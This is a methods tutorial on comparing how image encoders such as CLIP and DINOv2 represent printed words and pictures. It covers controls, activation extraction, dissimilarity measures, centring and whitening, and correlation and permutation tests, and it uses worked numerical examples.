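For the word-word table, Gjølbye and colleagues built 150 sets of three words, each with a word, a synonym and a neighbour that differs from the word by one letter, such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch". "Torch" should be closer to "flashlight" if meaning determines the arrangement, and closer to "touch" if spelling does. The test favours spelling, because the neighbour looks nearly identical to the word while the synonyms are 1.2 letters longer on average. Some items are also doubtful, since the neighbours include strings such as "icc" and "lan", and "torch" means a flashlight mainly in British English.

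### Blank rectangles

Karki and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict the length of a word from an encoder's activations. The classifier could succeed without any information about letters, because longer words are wider. As a control, they replaced each word with a filled rectangle of the same colour, position and height, with a width proportional to the number of letters. They trained the classifier on these images too, and subtracted its score on the rectangles from its score on the words.

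The researcher can compute a dissimilarity matrix for the rectangles and compare it with the word-word table. Blocks that appear in both may come from width alone. Each word's measured width is better to use than its number of letters, because "comb" and "lime" both have four letters but "comb" is wider in most fonts.

### Phase-scrambled lettering

A rectangle is much plainer than a word, so Gjølbye and colleagues made a control that covers the same part of the background with something closer to lettering. They started from the word's opacity mask, which records how strongly the lettering covers each pixel in the box around the word. A Fourier transform rewrites the mask as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). Letters have sharp edges because many waves line up at those edges.

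The team gave the waves random phases and converted them back into a mask, which turned the letters into a patch of texture. They rescaled the patch's opacity to match the original mask's mean and spread, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. Finally, they printed the patch on the same photograph in the same colour and position as the word.

The match is not exact, because the conversion and the cut-off can change the amplitudes and the total amount of ink, and the texture has no pen strokes. Subtracting the control therefore removes much of the effect of covering the background but leaves some of the effect of letter shapes. The team reached the same qualitative conclusions without the subtraction, so those conclusions do not depend on the control being perfect.

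### Writing already in the photographs

A photograph of a bakery may include a sign that reads "bakery". Its activation could then be close to that of the printed word, and the matching cell in the word-picture table would be low, because of shared letters rather than shared meaning. Other writing in a photograph can also make it more similar to word images in general.

Gjølbye and colleagues screened their backgrounds with the text detector CRAFT and then inspected every selected photograph themselves. For the pictures of objects, they preferred classes with little detected text. They also repeated the comparison using only photographs in which CRAFT found no text, which left enough pictures for 195 of the 200 names.

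### An illustrative design

No published study has used the following illustrative design, but a reader could run it on an ordinary computer. It has 24 words in four categories. Each category contains three four-letter words and three five-letter words, so length cannot produce category blocks. Each word has a spelling neighbour of the same length, shown in brackets.

| Category | Four letters | Five letters |
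|---|---|---|
| Animals | bear (beer), wolf (golf), duck (dusk) | horse (house), goose (noose), sheep (sheet) |
| Vehicles | boat (boot), ship (shop), bike (bite) | train (brain), ferry (merry), truck (trick) |
| Tools | rake (cake), fork (form), comb (tomb) | spade (space), drill (frill), spoon (spool) |
| Fruit | pear (year), plum (plug), lime (time) | peach (beach), grape (grace), lemon (demon) |

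The list is not perfectly balanced. "Bear" and "pear" are a useful pair because their spellings are similar and they belong to different categories. But "horse" and "goose" are both animals and share three letters in the same positions, so the analysis still has to account for spelling.

Each word appears in three fonts, two sizes and two vertical positions, which makes 12 renderings. All of them use dark lettering on the same light background. Wuggy generates one pseudoword for each word. Short English pseudowords are often one letter away from a real word, so the reader should at least reject any that resemble a word in the list. Each object also has ten photographs with no writing in them. These will be hardest to find for vehicles, because ferries and trucks often have names painted on them.

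| Set | How many | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24 objects × 10 | 240 |
| Words | 24 × 12 renderings | 288 |
| Pseudowords | 24 × 12 renderings | 288 |
| Spelling neighbours | 24 × 12 renderings | 288 |
| Rectangles of the words' measured width | 24 × 12 renderings | 288 |
| Phase-scrambled words | 24 × 12 renderings | 288 |
| Total | | 1,680 |

Averaging over renderings and photographs leaves 276 pairs in each of the word-word and picture-picture tables. The word-picture table has 576 cells, 24 of which compare a word with the object it names. A reader who also wants to study competition between words and pictures could print every word on one photograph of each object, which adds 576 images.

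## Extracting activations and computing the matrix

The researcher passes each image through the encoder, which produces many activations per image. The researcher then has to choose which activations to keep, whether to adjust them, and how to measure the dissimilarity between two of them. These choices can change the result. For example, depending on what the researcher subtracts from the activations, the activation for a printed word can look almost unrelated to the activation for the picture it names, or can point in exactly the same direction.

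### Reading out a vision transformer

A vision transformer converts each patch of an image into a vector called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 196 patch tokens. Most vision transformers add a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. All the tokens then pass through a series of blocks that combine information across them, and the class token comes to summarise the whole image.

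CLIP computes its embedding from the class token alone. After the last block, it normalises the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix. In CLIP-B, a small version with 12 blocks, the projection reduces the class token from 768 numbers to 512.

The embedding is the best choice for explaining CLIP's labels, because it is the only activation that CLIP compares with text. Lemesle and colleagues computed their CLIP matrices from it. However, the projection discards some information from the class token, and encoders trained without captions have no equivalent output. Gjølbye and colleagues instead used the class token after the last block, before the projection, which allows the same activation to be compared in CLIP and DINO.

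The class token is also available in earlier layers, but before the first block it is the same vector for every image, so every dissimilarity is zero.

The average of the patch tokens carries information about the image from the start of the network. It also exists in encoders without a class token, such as SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. Karki and colleagues stored both the class token and the patch average at every block.

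Averaging over patches weakens the effect of a printed word, because the word covers only a few patches. If it changes 10 of 196 tokens, the average moves by only about 5% of the typical change in those ten. The effect spreads in later blocks as the tokens exchange information. The patch average is also a problem at CLIP's last block, because the block's output patch tokens do not affect the embedding, so training does nothing to keep them useful.

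Averaging also discards the details of individual patches, which can be useful. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead compared images patch by patch to predict how well 70 image encoders would perform when connected to a language model. For each patch in one image, they found the most similar patch in the other, averaged these similarities, and then did the same in the opposite direction. Comparing patches raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.19 to 0.55. But this method is risky for words on a plain background, because most of the patches are blank and may match each other whatever the words are.

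Karki and colleagues found a strong link between words and pictures only in the deepest layers, so a test on one early layer could miss it. It is safer to compute a matrix for every layer, or to choose the layer before seeing any results.

"The last layer" can refer to activations before or after layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean of a token's own numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. It changes the dissimilarities because it makes the tokens more similar in length and can strengthen or weaken single dimensions. Karki and colleagues read their activations after this step, while Gjølbye and colleagues read theirs before the final normalisation. A report should therefore name both the layer and the exact point where the activations were read.

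### Reading out a convolutional network

Each convolutional layer in a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps instead of tokens. Each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern occurs at each position. In ResNet-152, a network for classifying photographs, the last stack contains 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 numbers.

A researcher can keep all 100,352 numbers, which preserves the position of everything in the image, but the same word printed slightly higher may then give a quite different activation. Averaging each grid leaves 2,048 numbers and removes most of the effect of position, so it is better for comparing words with pictures.

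Another option is the network's final output. Lemesle and colleagues used the last fully connected layer of ResNet-152 and of the older VGG-19. In both networks, this layer gives one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The matrix therefore compares images by their class scores, and it may show clear category blocks because the network was trained to separate those classes. The averaged feature maps would be a closer counterpart to CLIP's embedding. Some versions of CLIP have a convolutional image encoder, and their embedding is available as usual.

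### Storing and averaging the activations

Each encoder needs images of a particular size and colour scaling. Gjølbye and colleagues applied the published settings for each model to their 256-pixel images. These settings crop the image to its central 224 pixels for DINOv2 and shrink the whole image to 224 pixels for the other encoders. The same lettering was therefore 12.5% smaller for the other encoders than for DINOv2, which could matter for small print.

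Masking should be turned off when extracting activations from masked autoencoders. These encoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and their standard settings hide most of the patches, possibly including the word. Karki et al. and Gjølbye et al. both turned masking off.

If each word has several renderings, the researcher should average their activations before computing dissimilarities. Dissimilarities between individual renderings are usually larger because of variation in font and position, and averaging them afterwards does not remove this increase. Every word should also have the same number of renderings, because an average of fewer renderings contains more random variation and tends to lie farther from the other words' averages.

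Gjølbye and colleagues did not scale the activations to the same length before averaging, so longer activations had more influence on the result. Scaling them first would give every rendering equal weight, but changes of the same size in two activations would no longer count equally, which would complicate any later subtraction.

### Three measures of dissimilarity

Let x and y be the activations for two images, each a list of p numbers, with xₖ and yₖ as the k-th number in each list. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them:

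√ Σ (xₖ − yₖ)²

The sum runs over all p dimensions. This distance depends on the lengths of the activations as well as their directions, so an image that produces a stronger response overall may be far from all the others.

Cosine dissimilarity depends only on direction. Writing ‖x‖ for the length of x, which is √ Σ xₖ², the formula is:

1 − Σ xₖyₖ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine dissimilarity is 0 for activations that point the same way, 1 for activations at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Lemesle and colleagues used it for their matrices, as did Teker and colleagues. It is a natural choice for CLIP's embedding because CLIP also compares images with texts by cosine. For activations of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine dissimilarity, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order.

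Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between the two lists of numbers. The researcher subtracts from each activation the mean of its own numbers, written x̄ and ȳ, and then computes the cosine dissimilarity:

1 − Σ (xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √ [Σ (xₖ − x̄)² · Σ (yₖ − ȳ)²]

Correlation distance suits brain scans, where a whole region may respond more strongly to one picture than to another. There is less reason to use it for an encoder. Rotating the axes of the activation space leaves Euclidean distance and cosine dissimilarity unchanged but can change correlation distance. When the mean of each activation vector is close to zero, correlation distance and cosine dissimilarity are almost equal.

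Values from different dissimilarity measures are not interchangeable. For example, suppose an encoder outputs three-dimensional vectors and gives (1, 0, 0) for a dog and (0, 1, 0) for a car. Their Euclidean distance is 1.41, their cosine dissimilarity is 1 and their correlation distance is 1.5.

The dissimilarity between a dog and a car is the same in either order, and every image has a dissimilarity of zero to itself. A matrix for n images therefore contains n(n − 1)/2 separate values. The ten images in each of Teker and colleagues' conditions give 45 values, and the 156 pictures in Lemesle and colleagues' matrices give 12,090. A between-condition matrix with n rows and m columns contains nm separate values, and its diagonal is not zero.

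### When a few dimensions dominate

The cosine similarity of two activations is a sum with one term per dimension, so a dimension with very large values can outweigh all the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine into these terms for several language models and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated the similarity between any two tokens. Image encoders may behave differently, which a researcher can check by averaging each dimension's term over many pairs of images.

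This effect can be strong. Suppose an activation has 768 numbers, where 767 are either 1 or −1, with signs that vary at random from image to image, and the last is always 30. Two such activations are unrelated except for that last number, yet their cosine is about 0.54. Correlation distance hardly helps, because the mean it subtracts from each activation is close to zero.

#### Centring

Centring subtracts the average activation over a set of images from each image's activation. The last number, which was 30 for every image, becomes zero, and the cosine falls to about zero.

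Word images can also share a large part of their activations. Gjølbye and colleagues measured this by subtracting the activation for each word's unreadable control, then dividing the squared length of the average word vector by the average squared length of the individual vectors. This ratio ranged from 27% in CLIP-B to 93% in the largest DINOv2, with a median of 88% over 14 models. When the vectors have similar lengths, the ratio is roughly the average cosine between two words. So before centring, almost any two words would have a cosine of about 0.93 in that DINOv2 model, whatever they meant.

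Features that all the images share, such as the white background or the presence of a printed word, may also explain some of the similarity that Teker and colleagues found between ink colours. They estimated a vector for each colour by averaging the embeddings of all images in that ink, and these vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.79. Shared features are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since word vectors estimated in the same way were more distinct.

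The result of centring depends on which images are included in the average. Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the average word vector from each word's vector and the average picture vector from each picture's, which removes what all words share and what all pictures share. Their two vocabularies had 43 names in common. The images of these names were identical in both, but their centred vectors differed because the other names in each vocabulary changed the averages.

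An unbalanced set can also make some vectors' directions more sensitive to random variation after centring. With three animals at (1, 0) and one vehicle at (0, 1), the average is (0.75, 0.25). After this is subtracted, the vehicle's vector is three times as long as each animal's, so random variation of the same size changes the animals' directions more. Using equal numbers in each category avoids this.

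#### Whitening

Centring does not help if the dominant dimension varies between images. If the last number in the invented example is 30 for half the images and −30 for the rest, its average is zero and centring leaves it unchanged. The cosine between two images is then about 0.54 or −0.54, depending almost entirely on whether that number has the same sign in both.

Whitening deals with this by making the activations vary equally in every direction. The researcher centres the activations and finds their principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other and give uncorrelated coordinates. The researcher then divides each coordinate by the standard deviation along its direction.

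Some directions vary so little that they may contain mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify it. Yang and colleagues therefore added a small constant, ε = 0.0001, to each variance. For an activation z, the average activation μ and a principal direction u with variance λ, the new coordinate is:

u · (z − μ) / √(λ + ε)

If λ is 0.00000001, plain whitening multiplies the coordinate by 10,000, while this version multiplies it by about 100. The constant barely affects a direction with a variance of 1. A suitable constant therefore depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ between layers.

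In one study's test of how well image encoders would work with language models, whitening alone raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.19 to 0.78. The same method without whitening scored 0.36 to 0.47 in the study's main comparison, so the size of the improvement depends on the set-up. The study compared nearest neighbours rather than dissimilarity matrices, but both depend on the same similarities between activations.

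Whitening can remove all the information from the matrix in a small study. Suppose a researcher has one averaged activation for each of 24 words and calculates the principal directions and variances from those 24 alone. The activations differ along at most 23 directions, and plain whitening equalizes the variance along them. If the activations differ along all 23, every pair of words has the same cosine dissimilarity, 24/23. Even 288 separate renderings would be too few for activations with 768 numbers. The researcher needs either a separate collection of several thousand images to estimate the variances or a much larger constant.

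The choice of that collection can also move words closer to pictures or farther away. Whitening shrinks directions with large variance and stretches those with small variance. The direction that separates words from photographs is likely to have a large variance in a collection that mixes the two, but may hardly vary in a collection of photographs without writing. A researcher who whitens should therefore also report the word-picture dissimilarities without whitening.

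### What a word printed on every picture does to the matrix

The arithmetic of cosine dissimilarity also matters when a study prints the same word on every picture. The following illustrative derivation, which does not come from a published study, assumes that printing the word adds a fixed vector w to the activation of every picture.

If x and y are the activations for two plain pictures, their lettered versions are x + w and y + w. The difference between these is:

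(x + w) − (y + w) = x − y

The Euclidean distance between the pictures therefore stays the same, whatever the word means.

Cosine dissimilarities usually shrink, and the calculation is simplest when x and y have length 1 and w has length m and is at right angles to both. The cosine changes from x · y to (x · y + m²) / (1 + m²). A dissimilarity of d therefore becomes:

d / (1 + m²)

Every dissimilarity shrinks by the same factor, so the pattern in the matrix remains while its values fall.

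Adding the same vector to every activation lowers their cosine dissimilarities when it gives the activations more in common and raises them when it removes something they shared. For example, adding (−0.5, −0.5, 0) to the dog at (1, 0, 0) and the car at (0, 1, 0) makes the two activations point in opposite directions, so their dissimilarity rises from 1 to 2. Adding this vector centres the activations, because their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

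#### A numerical example

Suppose the three dimensions stand for animal, vehicle and lettering. The word "animal" could add a shared vector, (2, 0, 0), which points in the direction of pictured animals. It could instead add a separate vector, (0, 0, 2), which is orthogonal to that direction, or the sum of the two, (2, 0, 2).

| Comparison | No word | Separate (0, 0, 2) | Shared (2, 0, 0) | Mixture (2, 0, 2) |
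|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pictures lettered: Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Both pictures lettered: cosine dissimilarity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| Lettered car and plain dog: cosine dissimilarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.333 |

*Dissimilarities between a dog and a car after adding the word "animal"*

With the separate vector, the lettered dog is (1, 0, 2) and the lettered car is (0, 1, 2), and their cosine dissimilarity falls from 1 to 0.2. With the shared vector, they are (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and the dissimilarity falls to 0.106. Lemesle and colleagues saw a general drop of this type in CLIP, but because dissimilarity falls in both cases, the drop on its own does not show which one applies.

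Comparing the lettered car with the plain dog is more informative. Their dissimilarity stays at 1.0 with the separate vector, which adds nothing to the car that the plain dog also has. It falls to 0.106 with the shared vector, because the word moves the car towards pictures of animals.

The mixture gives 0.333, but so would a shared vector without any lettering component, (0.894, 0, 0). A value between the extremes therefore shows that the word has something in common with the pictured animal, but not whether the word also has a large component of its own. Images of the word alone are better for testing that.

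#### Category blocks

We can test whether a shared word disrupts the category blocks in a within-condition matrix by adding a second animal, a cat, and a second vehicle, a bus, to the example. Each picture also gets a component of length 0.5 in its own dimension, so that the dog and the cat are similar but not identical.

| Pair of pictures | No word | Separate "animal" | Shared "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
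| Dog and cat | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| Car and bus | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Dog and car | 1.000 | 0.238 | 0.139 |

*Cosine dissimilarities when both pictures in the pair have the same lettering*

The animals and the vehicles still form blocks in both cases. The shared word lowers the value for the dog and the cat more than the value for the car and the bus, but the gap is only about 0.02. That would be hard to see in a coloured matrix, and variation between real pictures could easily hide it. Printing "vehicle" instead would reverse the gap, so a careful comparison of the two matrices could in principle detect it. Finding that the blocks survive the lettering is therefore not enough to rule out a shared representation.

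#### Centring lettered pictures

Centring can remove the effect that the researcher wants to measure. The average of the lettered pictures also contains w, so subtracting that average removes w and leaves the lettered pictures with the same centred activations as the plain ones. In the two-picture example, the centred dissimilarity between the lettered car and the plain dog is 2 whether the word is separate or shared.

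The researcher can instead subtract the average of the plain pictures from both sets. The dissimilarity is then 1.33 for the separate word and 0.55 for the shared one, so the two remain distinguishable.

#### Departures from the assumption

The derivation assumes that the encoder adds a fixed vector for each word. In real encoders, the word covers different parts of different pictures, tokens affect each other in ways that depend on their contents, and layer normalisation rescales the result. The derivation therefore shows what can and cannot be inferred from a matrix in the simplest case, but it does not predict exact values for CLIP.

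Gjølbye and colleagues ran a related test with pairs of words, such as "input" and "sound", which both hint at "microphone". They showed the two words together, subtracted each word's separate effect from the joint effect, and checked whether the remainder pointed towards the target word. They found no significant sign of this in any model after correcting for the number of models. As they point out, this does not prove that the effects simply add up. The test also used only twelve independent sets of words and provides little evidence about adding a word to a picture.

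A researcher can measure how closely an encoder follows the assumption. For one word printed on 24 photographs, subtracting the activation for each plain photograph from the activation for its lettered version gives 24 difference vectors. The researcher divides the squared length of the average vector by the average squared length of the 24 vectors. A result of 1 means the word adds the same vector to every photograph. If the differences are unrelated but similar in length, the result will be about 1/24, or 0.04.

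### Why words on their own need centring

Images of words alone avoid mixing a word with a picture, but their activations may consist mostly of what all printed words have in common. Suppose the word "animal" on a plain background has the activation (0.5, 0, 5), where 0.5 is the animal component and 5 is the lettering component. Its cosine with the picture of a dog at (1, 0, 0) is 0.10, so the dissimilarity is 0.90. A researcher could easily conclude that the word and the picture are unrelated, even though they share the animal component.

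If the word "vehicle" has the activation (0, 0.5, 5), the average of the two words is (0.25, 0.25, 5), and subtracting it from "animal" leaves (0.25, −0.25, 0). The average of the dog and the car is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and subtracting it from the dog leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). These two vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The difference between the two words matches the difference between the two pictures, but the lettering component hid this match before the averages were subtracted.

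Even before centring, "animal" has a cosine of 0.10 with the dog and "vehicle" has a cosine of 0, so the matching word is closer. Karki and colleagues use this kind of difference when they compare an object's name with a similarly spelled word. The sign of the difference is informative without centring, but its size depends partly on the strength of the lettering component. If that component were 10 instead of 5, the difference would be only about 0.05.

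The researcher needs the original dissimilarities to tell matching layouts from intermingling, because centring removes the difference between them. If neither word had a lettering component, so that "animal" were (0.5, 0, 0) and "vehicle" were (0, 0.5, 0), the centred cosine would also be 1.

The perfect match in this example is also partly due to having only two words and two pictures. After centring, the two word vectors are exact opposites, and so are the two picture vectors. The matched and mismatched cosines therefore always have the same size and opposite signs. If "animal" has a cosine of 1 with the dog, it must have a cosine of −1 with the car. Even if the encoder had arranged the words at random, the matching pairs would have the higher values about half the time.

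A real test therefore needs many items. The centred picture vectors still add up to zero, so a word that is similar to its own picture must be somewhat dissimilar to the others on average. With 24 pictures of equal vector length, the average mismatched cosine is −1/23 of the matched one. If the matched cosine is 0.5, the average mismatched cosine is about −0.02, though individual mismatched values can vary.

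## Comparing matrices and testing the result

To test whether words and pictures have matching layouts, a researcher correlates the entries above the diagonal in the word-word table with the corresponding entries in the picture-picture table. Including the zeros on the diagonal would usually inflate the correlation.

### Correlating two tables

The items cat, dog, car and bus give six pairs. The invented values below make up one table for pictures and two possible tables for words, one based on meaning and the other on spelling.

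| Pair | Pictures | Words arranged by meaning | Words arranged by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| cat, car | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| cat, bus | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| dog, car | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| dog, bus | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| car, bus | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), replaces each value with its rank. In the picture table, cat-dog has rank 1, car-bus has rank 2 and cat-bus has rank 6. If d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables, N is the number of pairs and there are no ties, then:

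ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [N(N² − 1)]

When the words are arranged by meaning, cat-dog and car-bus have the same ranks as they do for the pictures, and the other four pairs each differ by one rank. Σd² is therefore 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. When the words are arranged by spelling, Σd² is 48 and ρ is −0.37. Cat-dog contributes most of that sum because it is the most similar pair of pictures and the least similar pair of words.

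Ranks are useful because the two tables may have different scales. A large lettering component shared by all the words can shrink their cosine dissimilarities without changing their order.

Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), measures how often the two tables put two pairs in the same order. Six pairs give 15 such comparisons. For the words arranged by meaning, 13 agree and 2 disagree, so τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. For the words arranged by spelling, 5 agree and 10 disagree, so τ is (5 − 10)/15, or −0.33.

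Correlation measures treat ties differently. Suppose the researcher compares the pictures with a simple category matrix that has 0 for cat-dog and car-bus and 1 for the other four pairs. Eight comparisons agree, and the other seven are ties in the category matrix. The version of Kendall's τ called τ-a still divides by all 15 comparisons and gives 0.53. τ-b adjusts for ties and gives 0.73, so the crude matrix scores as well as the word table, which has 13 comparisons in the right order. Spearman's ρ also gives it a high score, 0.83. τ-a is therefore safer for comparing hypotheses with different numbers of ties. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster alternative to τ-a, called ρ-a.

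### Building model matrices

The researcher can also compare the word table with model matrices for different hypotheses.

The category matrix used above cannot predict any difference between one animal and another.

A spelling matrix can use edit distance, the fewest single-letter changes that turn one word into the other, divided by the length of the longer word. "Cat" and "car" get 1/3, and the other five pairs get 1. Distances vary more in longer lists, where "bear" and "pear" get 0.25 and "horse" and "goose" get 0.4.

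A pixel matrix compares the images themselves. The researcher treats the pixel values of each word image as one long list and computes the distance between each pair of lists. The analysis can also include matrices from the blank-rectangle and untrained-network controls described earlier.

A meaning matrix can come from a word hierarchy such as WordNet, from people's judgements or from a language model. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of scenes on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and to do the same with 100 captions describing the scenes. Averaged over participants, the photograph and caption matrices had a Spearman correlation of 0.781. Either type of judgement could therefore supply a usable meaning matrix, at least for whole scenes.

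Matrices from language models may fit pictures less well. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarities of photographs with those of their captions. Two city photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their captions had 0.44. Two photographs of a small bird on a branch had a cosine similarity of −0.06, while their captions had 0.97. The gap exceeded 0.4 for about 2% of the pairs in the collection. A modest correlation between a picture table and a meaning matrix built from text therefore does not prove that the encoder represents pictures badly.

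Gideoni and colleagues also found that cosines from CLIP's image encoder typically differed by about 0.15 from those from its text encoder. This difference includes any shift in overall level, which a rank correlation ignores, so the two patterns may agree better than they appear to from this figure. Still, CLIP's own text encoder is a poor source for the meaning matrix, because training fitted the two encoders to each other.

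### Separating overlapping explanations

Partial correlation can separate model matrices that overlap, such as those for spelling and meaning. It estimates how strongly two tables, A and B, agree once the researcher has removed what a third, C, predicts about each:

r(AB·C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)) / √[(1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²)]

Suppose a word table correlates at 0.60 with the spelling matrix and at 0.18 with the meaning matrix, and those two matrices correlate at 0.30 with each other. The partial correlation with meaning, controlling for spelling, is zero because 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. If the correlation with meaning were 0.50 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.42.

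In the four-item example, the picture table and the word table arranged by meaning each have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the category matrix. Controlling for the category matrix lowers the correlation between the two tables from 0.89 to 0.64. Much of their agreement therefore came from the split between animals and vehicles.

Regression can compare the word table with several matrices at once by predicting each entry in the table as a weighted sum of the corresponding entries in the spelling, pixel, category and meaning matrices. The weight for the meaning matrix then reflects that matrix's contribution with the others held constant.

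Simkova and colleagues used regression with no negative weights to predict tables of brain responses to the photographs as weighted sums of individual participants' judgement tables. They tested the weights on data left out of the fitting. The correlation between the predictions and the brain tables peaked at 0.363 for judgements of photographs and 0.353 for judgements of captions.

These methods remove only what the control matrix measures. Edit distance rates "oat" and "mat" as equally similar to "cat", although "o" looks much more like "c" than "m" does. Regression also cannot separate the effects of category and word length if the two coincide completely in the list.

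### A worked case with shapes and colours

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) fitted two simple model matrices at every layer of Qwen 2.5 VL, which processes an image together with a written question and generates an answer. Unlike CLIP's image encoder, Qwen can change its activations for a picture in response to the question.

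In one study, researchers made 36 images, each showing a single object in one of six shapes and one of six colours. They gave the model every image twice, once with a question about the object's shape and once with a question about its colour. At each layer, they averaged the tokens that covered the object and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of images. They then correlated the resulting matrix with one containing 1 for pairs with the same shape and 0 for the rest, and did the same for colour. These matrices measure similarity, but converting both to dissimilarities would give the same correlation.

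The shape matrix fitted better than the colour matrix with both questions. Asking about colour lowered the fit of the shape matrix and raised that of the colour matrix. Subtracting one similarity table from the other gave results consistent with this. In layers 16, 19 and 22, the shape question made different shapes less similar, while images of the same shape stayed about as similar or became more so. The colour question had a weaker effect, which appeared by layers 25 and 28.

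Song and colleagues correlated each matrix separately, without a partial correlation or a significance test. The two matrices are slightly correlated with each other (−0.17) even in this balanced design, because 90 of the 630 pairs of images share a shape, 90 share a colour and none share both. When both fits are positive, partial correlations would be a little higher than the separate ones, so this correlation does not undermine the result. A suitable significance test would shuffle the six shape labels among the six images of each colour, which would leave the colour matrix unchanged and show how well a shape matrix fits by chance.

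### Shuffling the items

The entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent. If an odd font pushes the word "cat" away from the others in a four-word matrix, it changes three of the six entries. With 24 words, each word affects 23 of the 276 entries. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would treat the 276 entries as independent observations and give a p-value that is far too small.

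Shinkareva and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to shuffle the items instead of the entries. The researcher reorders the rows and columns of one table in the same way and recomputes the correlation. Repeating this shows which correlations arise when the words have no particular connection to the pictures. The p-value is the share of orders, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the observed one.

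Four items have only 24 possible orders, so p cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. For the words arranged by meaning, p is 3/24, or 0.125, because three orders reach a correlation of 0.89 or more: the true order, another that ties with it, and the order that swaps "cat" with "dog", which gives a perfect 1. A test that treated the six entries as independent would have given 0.017.

The category matrix is even harder to test with four items. It stays the same when cat and dog change places, when car and bus change places, and when the animals change places with the vehicles. The 24 orders therefore produce only three different matrices, and p cannot fall below 8/24, or 0.33.

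To test whether the word table matches the pictures beyond their categories, a researcher can shuffle only within categories. The example then has four possible orders, with correlations of 0.89, 1, 0.54 and 0.43, and the true order has the second-highest correlation. So there is no evidence that the word "cat" corresponds to the picture of a cat rather than the picture of a dog, even though the partial correlation was 0.64.

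With 24 words, the number of orders is astronomical, so the researcher draws a random sample of K orders. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one) / (K + 1)

With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The researcher should shuffle whole words, keeping all 12 renderings of each word together. The renderings of a word form a group, and Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of grouped samples need to preserve the grouping.

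The word-picture table needs a different score because its matching cells are the ones of interest. In the 24-word design, the researcher can subtract the average of the 24 matching cells from the average of the other 552. Shuffling the word labels shows how large this difference would be by chance. Shuffling them only within categories tests whether the written word "wolf" is closer to pictures of wolves than to pictures of other animals.

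### Resampling words and pictures

A small p-value makes it unlikely that the agreement is an accident of labelling, but it does not show how much the correlation would change with other words. To estimate this by bootstrapping, the researcher draws 24 items at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, computes the correlation for the new set, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these correlations indicates the uncertainty.

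Each draw should keep an item's word and pictures together, because the comparison depends on that pairing. To allow for the choice of photographs, the researcher can also resample the ten photographs within each item. A draw of 24 contains about 15 different items on average. Schütt and colleagues leave out the entries that compare an item with its own copy, because these are zero in both tables and would raise the correlation. In the 24-word design, this removes about 11 or 12 of the 276 entries per draw.

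In simulations, the bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more stimuli. With fewer, it overestimated the uncertainty, so confidence intervals from 24 words would probably be too wide.

Schütt and colleagues also simulated studies that ignore the choice of stimuli. They made two models that performed equally well on a pool of 1,000 stimuli and tested them on small samples from it. Tests that accounted only for differences between participants often declared one model better. The false positive rate, which should have been 5%, grew with the number of participants and reached 60% with 40, because more participants made it easier to detect differences specific to the chosen stimuli. The same could happen in a study that runs many encoders on a single list of words, because adding encoders does not make the list more representative.

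A study may want its conclusion to hold for new words and for new encoders trained in the same way. Resampling both together seems natural, but Schütt and colleagues showed that it counts random noise three times. Their correction combines three bootstrap variances, from resampling words only, encoders only and both:

corrected variance = 2 × (words only + encoders only) − both

A test of the correlation between two matrices against zero is easy to pass. Stimuli that are physically very alike tend to be similar in every representation, so even unrelated systems usually have positively correlated matrices. Comparing hypotheses directly is more useful. In each bootstrap draw, the researcher can correlate the meaning and spelling matrices with the encoder's matrix and subtract the spelling correlation from the meaning correlation, then check whether the difference is reliably positive across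 draws.

### A noise ceiling without noise

A noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the data. In brain and behavioural studies, researchers usually estimate it from the agreement between participants. In Simkova and colleagues' study, averaged tables for photographs and captions had a correlation of 0.781, but correlations between single participants' tables averaged only 0.161. The lower figure may be near the noise ceiling for such noisy individual tables.

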